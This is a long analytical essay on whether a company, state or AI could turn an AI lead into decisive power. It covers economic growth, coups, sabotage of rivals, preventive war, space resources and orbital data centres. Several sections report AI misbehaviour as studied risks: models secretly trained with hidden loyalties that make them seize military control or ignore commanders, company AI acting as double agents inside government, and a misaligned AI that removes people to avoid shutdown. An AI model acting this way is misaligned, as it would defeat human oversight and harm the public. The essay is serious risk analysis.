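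The two sides therefore disagree largely about how fast the last tasks will be automated, and the economic data cannot yet settle that. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most American firms were using AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on national productivity still appeared small. Slow adoption gives followers time to catch up, since a leader whose companies barely use its AI has little extra income to reinvest in hardware. But one would also expect small effects early in an acceleration, when few tasks are fully automated.

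## Decisive strategic advantage, and who could prevent it

A leader can outgrow every rival economically, as in many of RAND's simulations, and still be unable to command them. A decisive strategic advantage requires much more than faster growth. Under Bostrom's definition, quoted by Forethought, an actor must have technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor that could take over the world but chose not to would still have a decisive strategic advantage.

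How large an advantage must be to be decisive also depends on the competition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because the winner may have to be safe from every counter-attack.

| Position | What the leader has | What others can still do |
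|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | All the sales in one market | Tax it, regulate it or break it up |
| Hegemony | More power than any other state, and the main say over international rules | Refuse, form alliances and defend themselves |
| Decisive economic advantage | A lead in income that keeps growing | Use force, or weaken the feedback behind the lead |
| Decisive strategic advantage | The ability to dominate everyone | Nothing that would stop the leader |

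The United States has failed to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, even though American output is hundreds of times North Korea's, well past the 100-fold gap that RAND uses as its threshold. A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to include a way to overcome its nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which leaves nuclear deterrence intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which undermines it. A cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure would give its owner subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly would take something like a reliable missile defence, or sensors that could find every hidden submarine and mobile launcher.

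AI might bring such sensors much sooner than navies expect. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, imagines that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and submarines built to stay hidden for decades might be easy to find. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, also considers whether AGI would mainly spread destructive power, so that more countries and groups could do terrible damage but none would dominate.

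Those racing to build AI may want less than world domination. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that advocates of racing typically avoid Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority" instead. The United States could have that superiority and other countries could still refuse its demands. A rival would struggle to tell which aim the United States was pursuing, because both start with building the same data centres.

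### What a few months are worth

A lead measured in months means little without a growth rate. If capability doubles every *D* months, a leader that is *L* months ahead on the same path is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

| Capability doubles every | Four-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2.5 times | 4 times |
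| 1 month | 16 times | 64 times |

Anthropic briefly had a lead of about four months among public models in November 2026. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI workers the world could run would grow 25-fold each year, which implies a doubling about every 2.6 months. At that rate, a six-month lead would mean a fivefold advantage in AI workers.

The fast rate also has to last. Suppose capability doubles monthly for three months and then levels off, and the follower begins the same spurt six months after the leader. The leader's advantage peaks at eightfold in the third month, stays there until the follower starts to catch up in the sixth, and is gone by the ninth.

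A leader with 64 times as many AI workers could design weapons quickly, but factories would still have to build them and soldiers or robots would have to use them, so its army would not be 64 times as strong. The leader would have to keep its advantage long enough to turn designs into equipment, or find a way to win with software alone.

### Can gradual progress produce a decisive lead?

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a lead of months could be decisive even without an intelligence explosion, contrary to what the table suggests. He assumed, for the sake of argument, a gradual transition like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. In the industrial era, he reasoned, a state 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could probably have conquered them. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology,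 and a company could keep one by hoarding its discoveries, because it would have fewer secrets to guard than a whole industrial economy, and only for a few years.

A few months later Kokotajlo found a mistake in this argument. As he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he had confused the number of ideas that only the leader has with the time a follower needs to match them. Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and the follower gains 10 ideas a year, so the follower is three years behind. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 100 ideas a year, and the leader needs 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

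A leader that gets most of its ideas from public research cannot build up secrets that fast. Kokotajlo compares the two projects to cars with a strong wind behind them. If the wind provides 90% of the leading car's acceleration, that car's lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks a lot in time. He concludes that the more widely progress is shared, the less likely a decisive advantage becomes.

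He made an exception for a single company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years, which he thought would probably be enough. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much of its own progress the leader produces. A laboratory whose AI systems did nearly all its research in secret would gain little from the outside progress that helps its rivals. Kokotajlo assumed roughly this kind of leader in his 2025 exchange with Davidson.

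Paul Christiano, whose forecasts of gradual progress had prompted the original argument, agreed that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a company taking over the US government through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery", not going to war with it.

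### A company with more factories than the world

A company that owns mines, power stations and data centres depends on a government to respect its ownership. That government can tax the profits, withdraw a permit or send police to a site, and another country's government could bomb the site. To turn resources into lasting power, the company would have to grow too fast for governments to respond, make them dependent on it, or gain control of their leaders.

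In an essay for Forethought, Davidson works out how fast the company would have to grow. It would first gain a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by being the first to automate AI research. It could entrench this monopoly by buying most of the world's AI compute, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its competitors. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality, but very few of the factories and machines that this labour needs.

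The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, so the company could not simply buy a majority of it, even at $1 trillion a year. It would have to build machines that build more machines. Davidson generously assumes that it acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before a competitor matches its AI. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

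Slower doubling leaves the company far short, even if everyone else's capital stops growing.

| Company's capital doubles every | Value after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2.2 years |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| 12 months | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI and thought monthly doubling unlikely. In a later note, he wrote that he should have considered the more capable AI that would exist just after a software intelligence explosion, and that the company's success now seemed more plausible. He still thought it would require a strong monopoly, self-replicating machines and no government intervention.

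The last of these looks hardest to get. With monthly doubling, the company would own $8 trillion of capital after three months and $64 trillion after six, all of it on some country's land. Officials would have strong reasons to intervene because factories on that scale could make weapons. But they would have very little time, because the company would grow eightfold during a three-month court case. Davidson expects the company to exploit this by fighting antitrust action in court, lobbying hard and warning that disruption would damage the economy.

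Cotra describes a route to power that needs far fewer factories. Police, auditors and armies will increasingly need AI to defend against other people's AI. If one company's systems become vastly better than the rest, nothing else will be able to defend against them, and the government will have to rely on that company for protection. If the company had trained its AI to follow the chief executive, the government would in effect be staffed by double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

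She considers keeping several companies level with one another so that none becomes indispensable, but a closer race leaves each less time to make its AI safe. She also proposes requiring companies to sell access to the models they use internally. They would have to train models to obey the law rather than the company, and have internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training one that doesn't. An outside party would verify both the training and the controls.

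### What a government can do to a company

The American government has taken over private industries before. It ran the country's railroads from the end of 1917 until 1920. In 1952 President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. A government can seize a company's property quickly, but the courts may protect the owner, even one who is trying to become more powerful than the state.

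A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is a recent, small-scale test. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep a supplier out of military systems.

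The courts disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Cotra's double agent scenario is an extreme version of the same concern.

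So the government could act against a leading AI company and hold its position in court, at least for a while. But the Pentagon could do without Anthropic's models because other companies sold models of similar quality. Excluding Anthropic also didn't give the government control of the company, which in November released the highest-scoring public model up to that time. If one company had the only AI able to protect the country, excluding it would hurt the government more than the company.

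Officials might then take the company over. A reader named Linch, replying to Cotra, thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. After a takeover, the president's administration might decide what values the most advanced AI had and when anyone else could use it, so the company's power would pass to whoever controlled the government.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

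*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help it. Davidson discusses the paper in a 2025 AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, and Hadshar describes several of the mechanisms in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

A head of state could openly demand that military and government AI systems obey him personally rather than the constitution. As these systems took over more work, there would be fewer human officials who might oppose him. If he later cancelled an election, the AI systems doing much of the government's work would carry out the order. There might be no warning unless the systems had a way to report abuses.

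The head of an AI company could do something similar in secret by instructing the company's AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the generation after. A company with a large lead would probably be one of the government's few suppliers, so its models could run important military systems. The head of the company could then order them to seize control, or have them quietly ignore certain orders from their official commanders.

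Plotters could also gain from exclusive access to more capable AI. Millions of AI workers could plan the coup, break into computer systems and look for weaknesses in the defences, while the defenders had nothing comparable.

A rough calculation shows how much human refusal matters. Suppose a plot needs 100 people in key posts, and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If perfectly obedient AI replaces 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. But relying on AI also creates a weakness for the plotters. Copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so an auditor who found a hidden loyalty in one copy would have found it in all of them.

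Hadshar also explains how control of resources could become control of people. Today a billionaire who wants more work done has to find skilled people willing to do it, and very large organisations become hard to manage. With advanced AI, the billionaire could buy more compute and run more copies of the AI. Ordinary people would meanwhile lose the bargaining power that comes from their ability to work, which nobody can confiscate. An owner of chips and power stations could then do without the employees and guards who might have refused an order.

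This route works only after AI has taken over many sensitive jobs. A government can slow it by keeping people in those jobs, or by buying AI from several suppliers so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI doesn't affect every system. Hadshar pictures organisations with better AI gaining power mainly by turning the public against their opponents and making deals with potential critics, rather than by using robot armies. In this scenario, elections continue but decide very little.

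Plotters would not need a long lead either. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a forum post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, expects other companies to match those abilities soon. The post finds this worrying because more people could then disrupt important computer systems at a critical moment with only a few accomplices. Wider access also gives defenders better AI, but plotters still wouldn't need a large conspiracy.

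### Rival states and sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect other countries to stop a leader before it gains a decisive advantage. If a state appeared close to one, its rivals would fear that it might dominate them or lose control of its AI, so they would sabotage its project. A leader that expected sabotage would hold back. The three call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

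Attackers could choose from increasingly aggressive methods. They might begin by spying on the project, then bribe or blackmail an employee to tamper with its training data. Hackers could quietly damage the training process so that the finished AI performed worse than expected, much as the Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. If covert methods failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

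Hendrycks and colleagues think that superpowers are already in this position because data centres are hard to protect. No defence can currently stop hypersonic missiles from hitting one above ground. Building it underground could take three to five times as long and raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The builders would also have to worry about hackers, disloyal employees and sabotage during the work.

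Critics doubt that the standoff would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that it may arise by default, but says stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. Visibility may be the harder condition to meet. Pruet and colleagues warn that AI could make important discoveries inside a small data centre, where it would be essentially impossible for outsiders to observe them.

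*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI projects could become so resistant to hacking and other sabotage that rivals could threaten them only with missiles. A state might hesitate to start a war over a suspected training run, and the leader in AI might gamble on that hesitation. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree not to fortify their data centres, make clear in advance how they would respond, and accept inspections.

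Sabotage would work poorly against a leader that gained power mainly by acquiring resources. A training run has a location and an end date, but rivals may see no obvious moment when buying power sites, signing chip contracts and building factories becomes intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to spare data centres that only provide everyday AI services from sabotage. In RAND's model, a leader can widen its lead by reinvesting the income from such services, so sparing these data centres would protect one route to economic dominance.

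Other strategists would rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances between the powers, and more resilient societies. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Their plan includes ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. This approach avoids the risk of starting a war over a false alarm, but it works only if the follower can withstand whatever the leader develops.

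### When would a rival attack first?

A state that launches a preventive attack accepts a war now because it expects to be much weaker later. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, examines whether AGI could tempt states to attack for this reason. A state might attack to secure AGI's advantages for itself or to deny them to a rival.

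Whether the weaker side attacks depends on how suddenly its rival's advantages arrive. Pruet and colleagues compare two extremes. If more compute brings gradual improvements, the weaker side has little reason to attack, because it would lose more in a war than by tolerating its rival's lead. If AI abruptly gives the leader a decisive advantage, the weaker side may lose more by waiting than by fighting.

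Let *p* be the chance that the leader will dominate the follower if left alone, *H* the harm this would do, *q* the chance that an attack would prevent it, and *C* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack is worthwhile for the follower only if

*pqH* > *C*

Suppose the follower would lose 100 units if the leader came to dominate and 20 units by attacking, and an attack has a 50% chance of working. The follower gains by attacking if it thinks the chance of domination is above 40%. If the leader's advantage would arrive gradually and the follower would lose only 30 units from it, attacking is never worthwhile, because even if domination were certain, an attack would prevent an expected loss of only 15.

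In the formula, how sure the follower must be before it acts also depends on the weapon. Covert sabotage has a low *C*, so a follower might use it on moderate suspicion. If only missiles would work, *C* includes the risk of nuclear war, and the follower would wait until it was nearly sure, by which time the leader might be too strong.

Officials act on their own estimate of *p*, so their beliefs matter as much as the technology. Discussing the RAND research, the newsletter Import AI asks whether the AI race makes war more likely and answers, "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It warns that advisers who convince officials that AI could transform the world may also make them more willing to attack. But a government that sees no danger will do nothing while the front-runner in AI buys up the resources it needs.

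### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. It did not use this monopoly to take over the world, or even to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Some people urged it to do more. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

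The United States probably never had a decisive strategic advantage, as Bostrom defines it, during its nuclear monopoly. It had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. The Soviet Union had recently survived a German invasion that occupied much of its most productive territory and killed more than 20 million of its people, so losing several cities might not have made it surrender. Its army could have advanced into western Europe in response. Even after a successful bombing campaign, the United States would have had a vast country to occupy.

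American leaders also gained surprisingly little from threats. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, though only the United States had nuclear weapons. In 1946, American leaders had tried to turn their lead into a lasting arrangement by proposing international control of atomic energy. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* attributes the plan's failure to Stalin's realisation that the West could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, which would have secured American dominance for a generation.

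Moral objections, tiredness after a long war and caution worked against an attack. Dialogue Review reports Bostrom's view that people are wary of staking everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, and the United States was already the richest country in the world. It also seemed to have more time, because in mid-1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

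This history is a reason to doubt that a large technical lead automatically becomes control, but AI differs from the bomb in at least two ways. A nuclear weapon cannot help design the next one, so the American lead did not compound as a lead in AI might. Bombs also cannot run a conquered country, so the United States would have needed millions of soldiers and officials to govern the Soviet Union. A leader with enough obedient AI systems and robots might need very few people.

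Other differences make dominance harder today. Several countries now have nuclear weapons, and some can retaliate after a surprise attack, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1945. Leads in AI have also been much shorter than the four-year American lead in nuclear weapons. Even with help from spies, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, while a follower in AI can begin copying a model as soon as it goes on sale.

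The restraint of the 1940s may not carry over either. To exploit its nuclear monopoly, the United States would have had to make a single, unmistakable decision to kill huge numbers of people, and many officials and airmen would have had to take part. A leader that bought power stations, built robot factories and made other governments dependent on its AI would never have to give such an order.

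## Unclaimed resources in space

A leader that wants a mine or a power site on Earth usually has to buy it, and the seller can raise the price. Sunlight in space has no seller. The Sun shines in every direction, and the Earth catches only what falls on a disc of its own radius *R* at its distance *d* from the Sun. Its share of the total is

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (6,371 km)² / (4 × (149.6 million km)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

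or a little under half a billionth. Almost nobody has claimed any of the rest. In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson notes that harnessing all of it could multiply output by about a billion, if raw materials did not run short first.

### Keeping a lead and enlarging it

Davidson makes two claims about space, and the second needs a much stronger assumption than the first.

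Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Without new resources, even a country with 90% of world output would eventually lose its lead as others caught up in technology. But if it had already taken 90% of the solar system's resources, the others would have only the remaining tenth to use that technology on. To secure its lead this way, the country would only need to take a share of resources in proportion to its economy.

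The second claim is that space could enlarge the lead. A country with 60% of world output is the better test of this claim. If every country takes space resources in proportion to its output, this country's share stays at 60%, and the rest of the world keeps 40% of a vastly larger economy, which is plenty to defend itself with. To end up with more than 90%, the leader would have to turn an advantage of 1.5 to 1 into one of more than 9 to 1, which would take a race in which the winner gets nearly everything. Davidson finds such a race plausible but leaves the question open.

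Other countries that foresaw this might interfere while they still could. Davidson suggests that the leader might credibly commit to respecting their sovereignty. Trusting that commitment would be a large risk, because the other countries could not enforce it once the leader held most of the energy.

### A swarm that builds more of itself

The usual candidate for a winner-takes-all race is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³. Even a swarm that caught a thousandth of the Sun's output would receive about 2.2 million times as much sunlight as the Earth does, and some 19 billion times as much power as people now use, before conversion losses.

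Some people who work on space governance see three stages at which a single actor could take lasting control: first of Earth, through AI or self-replicating machines; then of the solar system, through a swarm that captures the Sun's energy; and finally of the galaxy. One proponent guesses that the first stage will determine about 70% of the outcome and the second nearly all the rest, because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could stop rivals from leaving for other stars.

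In the second stage, machines mine asteroids, turn the material into collectors and use the power to mine more. Growth is slow at first and then very fast. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's 2013 plan for dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and the machines mine 99% of the material in the last four. The proponent of the three stages estimates that the area of the collectors would grow about 80-fold in the first four years after this feedback loop began. A follower that started four years late would therefore need about 80 times the leader's initial investment to catch up, or $40 billion if the leader had spent $500 million. It might be unable to build and launch that much hardware at once.

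Four years is a long delay, though. Growth of 80-fold in four years means doubling about every seven and a half months, and shorter delays are far easier to make up.

| Follower starts late by | Investment needed to draw level |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times the leader's |
| 1 year | 3 times |
| 2 years | 9 times |
| 4 years | 80 times |

Leads in AI have recently lasted months. On these figures, a follower with a similar delay in space could catch up easily if it chose to, and a large government could afford even $40 billion. The swarm would be decisive only if the follower failed to notice it, could not launch, or grew far more slowly.

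Critics of the three-stage argument doubt that such a delay would occur. They argue that machines able to build a swarm could also build factories on Earth, so every country that had them would already be expanding as fast as it could. The proponent replies that a weaker country or an asteroid-mining company might invest in space while the others competed on Earth.

Secrecy would help, but the proponent gives only about a 20% chance that someone could pass off a growing swarm as ordinary asteroid mining, and then only briefly. One critic finds even this hard to believe, because most of the technology does not exist yet and a programme larger than Apollo would be difficult to hide.

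The timing is also guesswork. The proponent expects a full swarm to take 20 to 60 years, based largely on unpublished modelling. Another critic points out that, ignoring waste heat, an industry that doubled every month could grow from a million tonnes of equipment to the mass of Mercury in about four years. At that speed, a four-month delay would create a 16-fold gap and leave the follower much worse off than in the table.

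Being first would not guarantee control of sunlight. Collectors closer to the Sun shade those farther out, so a follower with more heat-resistant equipment could build inside the leader's orbit and take its light. To prevent this, the leader would have to defend the space around the Sun as well as occupy it.

Another objection is that growth on Earth might produce a dominant power before anyone builds much in space. The swarm would then matter only for Davidson's first claim, as a way for that power to keep its position.

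### Could debris keep rivals on the ground?

A modest head start would be worth much more if the leader could stop everyone else from launching. One conceivable way is to fill the orbits around the Earth with debris. Fin Moorhouse looks into this in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note that starts from the risk to a single rocket on its way out. The expected number of collisions bad enough to end the mission is

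*E* = *nσvT*

where *n* is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, *σ* the area that the rocket presents to them, *v* their speed relative to the rocket and *T* the time it spends among them. The chance of getting through unharmed is *e*⁻ᴱ.

Moorhouse infers from the record of satellites that about 10⁻¹¹ dangerous fragments pass through each square metre every second. A rocket that presents 100 square metres and takes 500 seconds to cross the debris zone has

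*E* = 10⁻¹¹ × 100 × 500 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one lethal collision in two million launches. The risk is tiny because the rocket is gone in about eight minutes, while a satellite stays among the debris for years.

The same difference explains why rockets could still leave Earth during a Kessler syndrome, in which fragments from one collision cause further collisions. Moorhouse considers a near-worst case in which space becomes 500,000 times as dangerous as it is now. *E* rises to 0.25, and 78% of rockets still get through. An operator would have to launch about 1.28 rockets for each success, so launching would cost about 28% more, plus the value of the lost cargo. But a typical satellite would face lethal collisions at a rate of about 100 a year, so low orbit would be useless for communications or for watching other countries' missiles.

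Moorhouse estimates that making conventional launches unfeasible would take around a million tons of debris in the worst mix of sizes and altitudes, assuming rockets were no better protected than today. The human-made objects now in orbit together weigh nearly 15,000 tons. A hostile actor could do more damage with less debris by releasing it deliberately, and Moorhouse takes this threat more seriously than an accident.

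Shielding makes debris much less effective at stopping rockets. Suppose there is so much debris that an unprotected rocket can expect 10 lethal collisions. Its chance of getting through is *e*⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000, and sending more rockets is hopeless. But if shielding stops 90% of those impacts, the expected number of lethal collisions falls to 1 and the chance of getting through rises to 37%. If it stops 99%, the chance is about 90%. Spacecraft already carry thin outer layers that break up a fragment on impact and spread its energy over a larger area, and big rockets can carry the extra weight more easily than small ones. Moorhouse thinks it more likely than not that rockets would eventually get through.

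Using debris to close off space would also face political obstacles. To benefit, the leader would first need a base beyond the Earth that could survive and grow without supplies from Earth. It would then have to launch enormous quantities of debris from sites that others could see and attack, and the debris would destroy its own satellites as well as theirs. Other countries could send up spacecraft before the debris blocked the way. These would only need to hinder the leader's base, which is easier than building a rival base. An actor strong enough to withstand this opposition could probably dominate the Earth directly and would have little need for debris.

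The study covers only debris, not attacks on launch sites or on rockets in flight, which Moorhouse says could be far more effective than debris. He also warns that a single actor could take most of the solar system without blocking anyone, by growing faster than its rivals.

### What the law lets an early arrival keep

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any country to appropriate space or a celestial body by claiming sovereignty, using it, occupying it or any other means. It also makes governments responsible for authorising and supervising what their companies do in space.

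The legal status of mining is less clear. A US act of 2015 allowed American citizens and companies to exploit space resources commercially (Phenomenal World, *Orbital Enclosure*, 2026). The US interpretation is that a company can own the material it extracts without owning the asteroid, much as a fishing company owns its catch without owning the sea. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States has promoted among its partners, reflect the same interpretation. Others argue that the treaty prohibits commercial mining. Japanese and American missions have brought back asteroid samples with little objection, but these were only grams of material collected for research.

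If the American reading prevails, the value of an early claim depends on the equipment a company has in place. A company with equipment on the best part of an asteroid has no right to the ground underneath, but a rival would have to work around it. Once the company has removed everything valuable, it no longer needs a title. The treaty sets no limit on how much sunlight anyone may collect. It also creates no body to enforce its rules, so a company that arrived later and felt cheated would have to rely on its own government.

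Orbits around the Earth have more detailed rules, because satellites that use the same radio frequencies interfere with one another. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, grants rights in the high geostationary orbit to whoever files first. Phenomenal World describes how governments and companies exploited this with "paper satellites", filings for spacecraft they did not really intend to launch. Filers could keep a rival out of a valuable slot, or sell or lease the rights later. For low orbits, companies need a government to sponsor their filings.

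In the United States, that process runs through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and early applicants have again had an advantage. According to TechFreedom's *Assembly Line Breaks Down* (2026), operators have had every incentive to file as early as possible, even if they are far from ready to launch, because filing early gains them protection from interference. The main check on this is a series of deadlines for launching the satellites.

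Regulators can waive these deadlines, but a company that misses one can still be penalized. Amazon was due to have 1,616 satellites in orbit by 30 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment*, reports that the FCC waived the deadline over SpaceX's opposition, letting Amazon keep its permission to build, but took away its spectrum priority until March 2028.

Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series Part 3* explains that new FCC rules also let an operator stay out of the "processing rounds" that determine who has priority. The operator then has fewer obligations and doesn't have to post a surety bond, for example, but it must operate compatibly with systems that arrive later.

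### Data centres in orbit

The first large test of these rules involves AI directly. In January 2026 SpaceX revealed plans for up to a million satellites that would work as data centres, running AI chips on solar power. Several other companies have plans of their own, which Shi and Christensen (2026), in *To ODC or not to ODC*, compiled in May for the Secure World Foundation. The largest are these:

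| Operator | Country | Planned satellites |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | United States | 1,000,000 |
| Starcloud | United States | 88,000 |
| Blue Origin | United States | 51,600 |
| Cowboy Space | United States | 20,000 |
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab | China | 2,800 |
| Google and Planet | United States | 81 |

SpaceX accounts for about 86% of the total. Only about 15,000 active satellites of any kind were in orbit when the list appeared, and Starcloud had launched one.

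On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved SpaceX's constellation, Starmind, but it has not yet approved any of the others. According to Marcia Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. These deadlines are generous, since a single satellite would meet SpaceX's obligations for the first nine years.

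SpaceX's application is a weak claim to spectrum, though it looks like a very large paper claim. According to an FCC notice (2026), SpaceX asked to skip the processing round and use its radio frequencies on a "non-interference, unprotected basis". It can accept those terms because the satellites would send most of their data by laser.

Physical room in orbit may be scarcer than radio spectrum. Most of the planned constellations would use "dawn-dusk" orbits, which follow the line between day and night and stay in almost constant sunlight. Shi and Christensen warn that approving a constellation of this size without thorough technical review could restrict access for later operators, and that the existing filing systems, which deal with radio interference, may not cover orbital crowding. A company that filled these orbits first might keep others out without any legal right to do so.

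It would still have to fill them, which depends on the price of a launch. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt of computing capacity on Earth, with a grid connection, would cost $37.6 billion over five years. In orbit it would cost $48.2 billion if launching costs $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50, assuming lighter equipment at the two lower launch prices. Launching cost about $1,500 per kilogram when the estimate appeared. Assuming no transformative AI, the study forecasts that orbital data centres will be a negligible share of the world's compute before 2030 but could make up much of the new capacity built later in the 2030s. SpaceX told investors that the project involved "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies".

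SpaceX's Starship is the only rocket on course to reach those prices soon, and its competitors are several years behind, according to the study. Once Starship is fully reusable, SpaceX could for some years be the only company able to carry heavy loads cheaply. It could use that time to secure orbits and build a supply chain. According to the study, this would give it a "structural moat" that might last long after rivals had comparable rockets. SpaceX also owns xAI, a frontier AI developer, so other AI companies that wanted chips in orbit would have to buy launches from a competitor.

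Cheap launch is much closer to being a strategic resource than sunlight, which is too plentiful for anyone to monopolize. Launch capacity is scarce and has no substitute, its owner can refuse to sell it, and a new heavy rocket takes many years to develop. SpaceX carried out about 82% of the world's commercial launches in 2025, according to tallies that Phenomenal World cites, and its Starlink network made up about two-thirds of all active satellites in low orbit by mid-2026.

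A company would also have to keep launching satellites to hold an early position in orbit. The cost study assumes that satellites last five years and that 9% of the chips fail each year and are not replaced, so about 62% (0.91⁵) would still work after five years. A company that stopped launching would lose most of its orbital computing power within a decade, and its orbits would become free as the satellites came down.

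Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, concludes that control over AI would move towards the launch sites and the few federal agencies that regulate them. Towns and states that can now block a data centre would lose their leverage, and so would countries that host data centres in exchange for access to AI. The federal government would keep strong control over future launches, but it could not send police to a satellite already in orbit, so Leicht wants remote shutdown systems installed before launch.

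Foreign rivals would have leverage too. China dominates the manufacture of solar panels, which an orbital build-up would need in huge numbers. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) also describes China's orbital computing constellation as part of its military and intelligence strategy. Satellites are easy to find and hard to protect, so a rival could destroy them if it felt threatened enough. Leicht thinks this balance could be volatile, because a country with a lead in launch capacity might put up satellites faster than its rivals could build weapons to shoot them down.

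## When the actor is an AI system

Companies and governments capture scarce resources for familiar human reasons, such as profit, fear or ambition, but a misaligned AI could do the same without any of these. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes an artificial agent, roughly, as a system with goals and beliefs about the world that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. Saying that such a system "wants" resources means that resources would serve its goals and that it acts accordingly, whether or not it feels anything.

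### Why many goals call for resources

Bostrom (2012) based the argument on two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable AI need not have humane aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that capable agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, and it overlaps heavily with the drives Omohundro had proposed a few years earlier.

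In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Pi has infinitely many digits, and more computers can calculate more of them, so the AI could use any amount of matter and energy. It would also have a reason to remove people if it could, because they might switch it off and because they are made of usable material.

Two groups of researchers have tried to turn this reasoning into mathematics.

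### An agent that takes from places it does not care about

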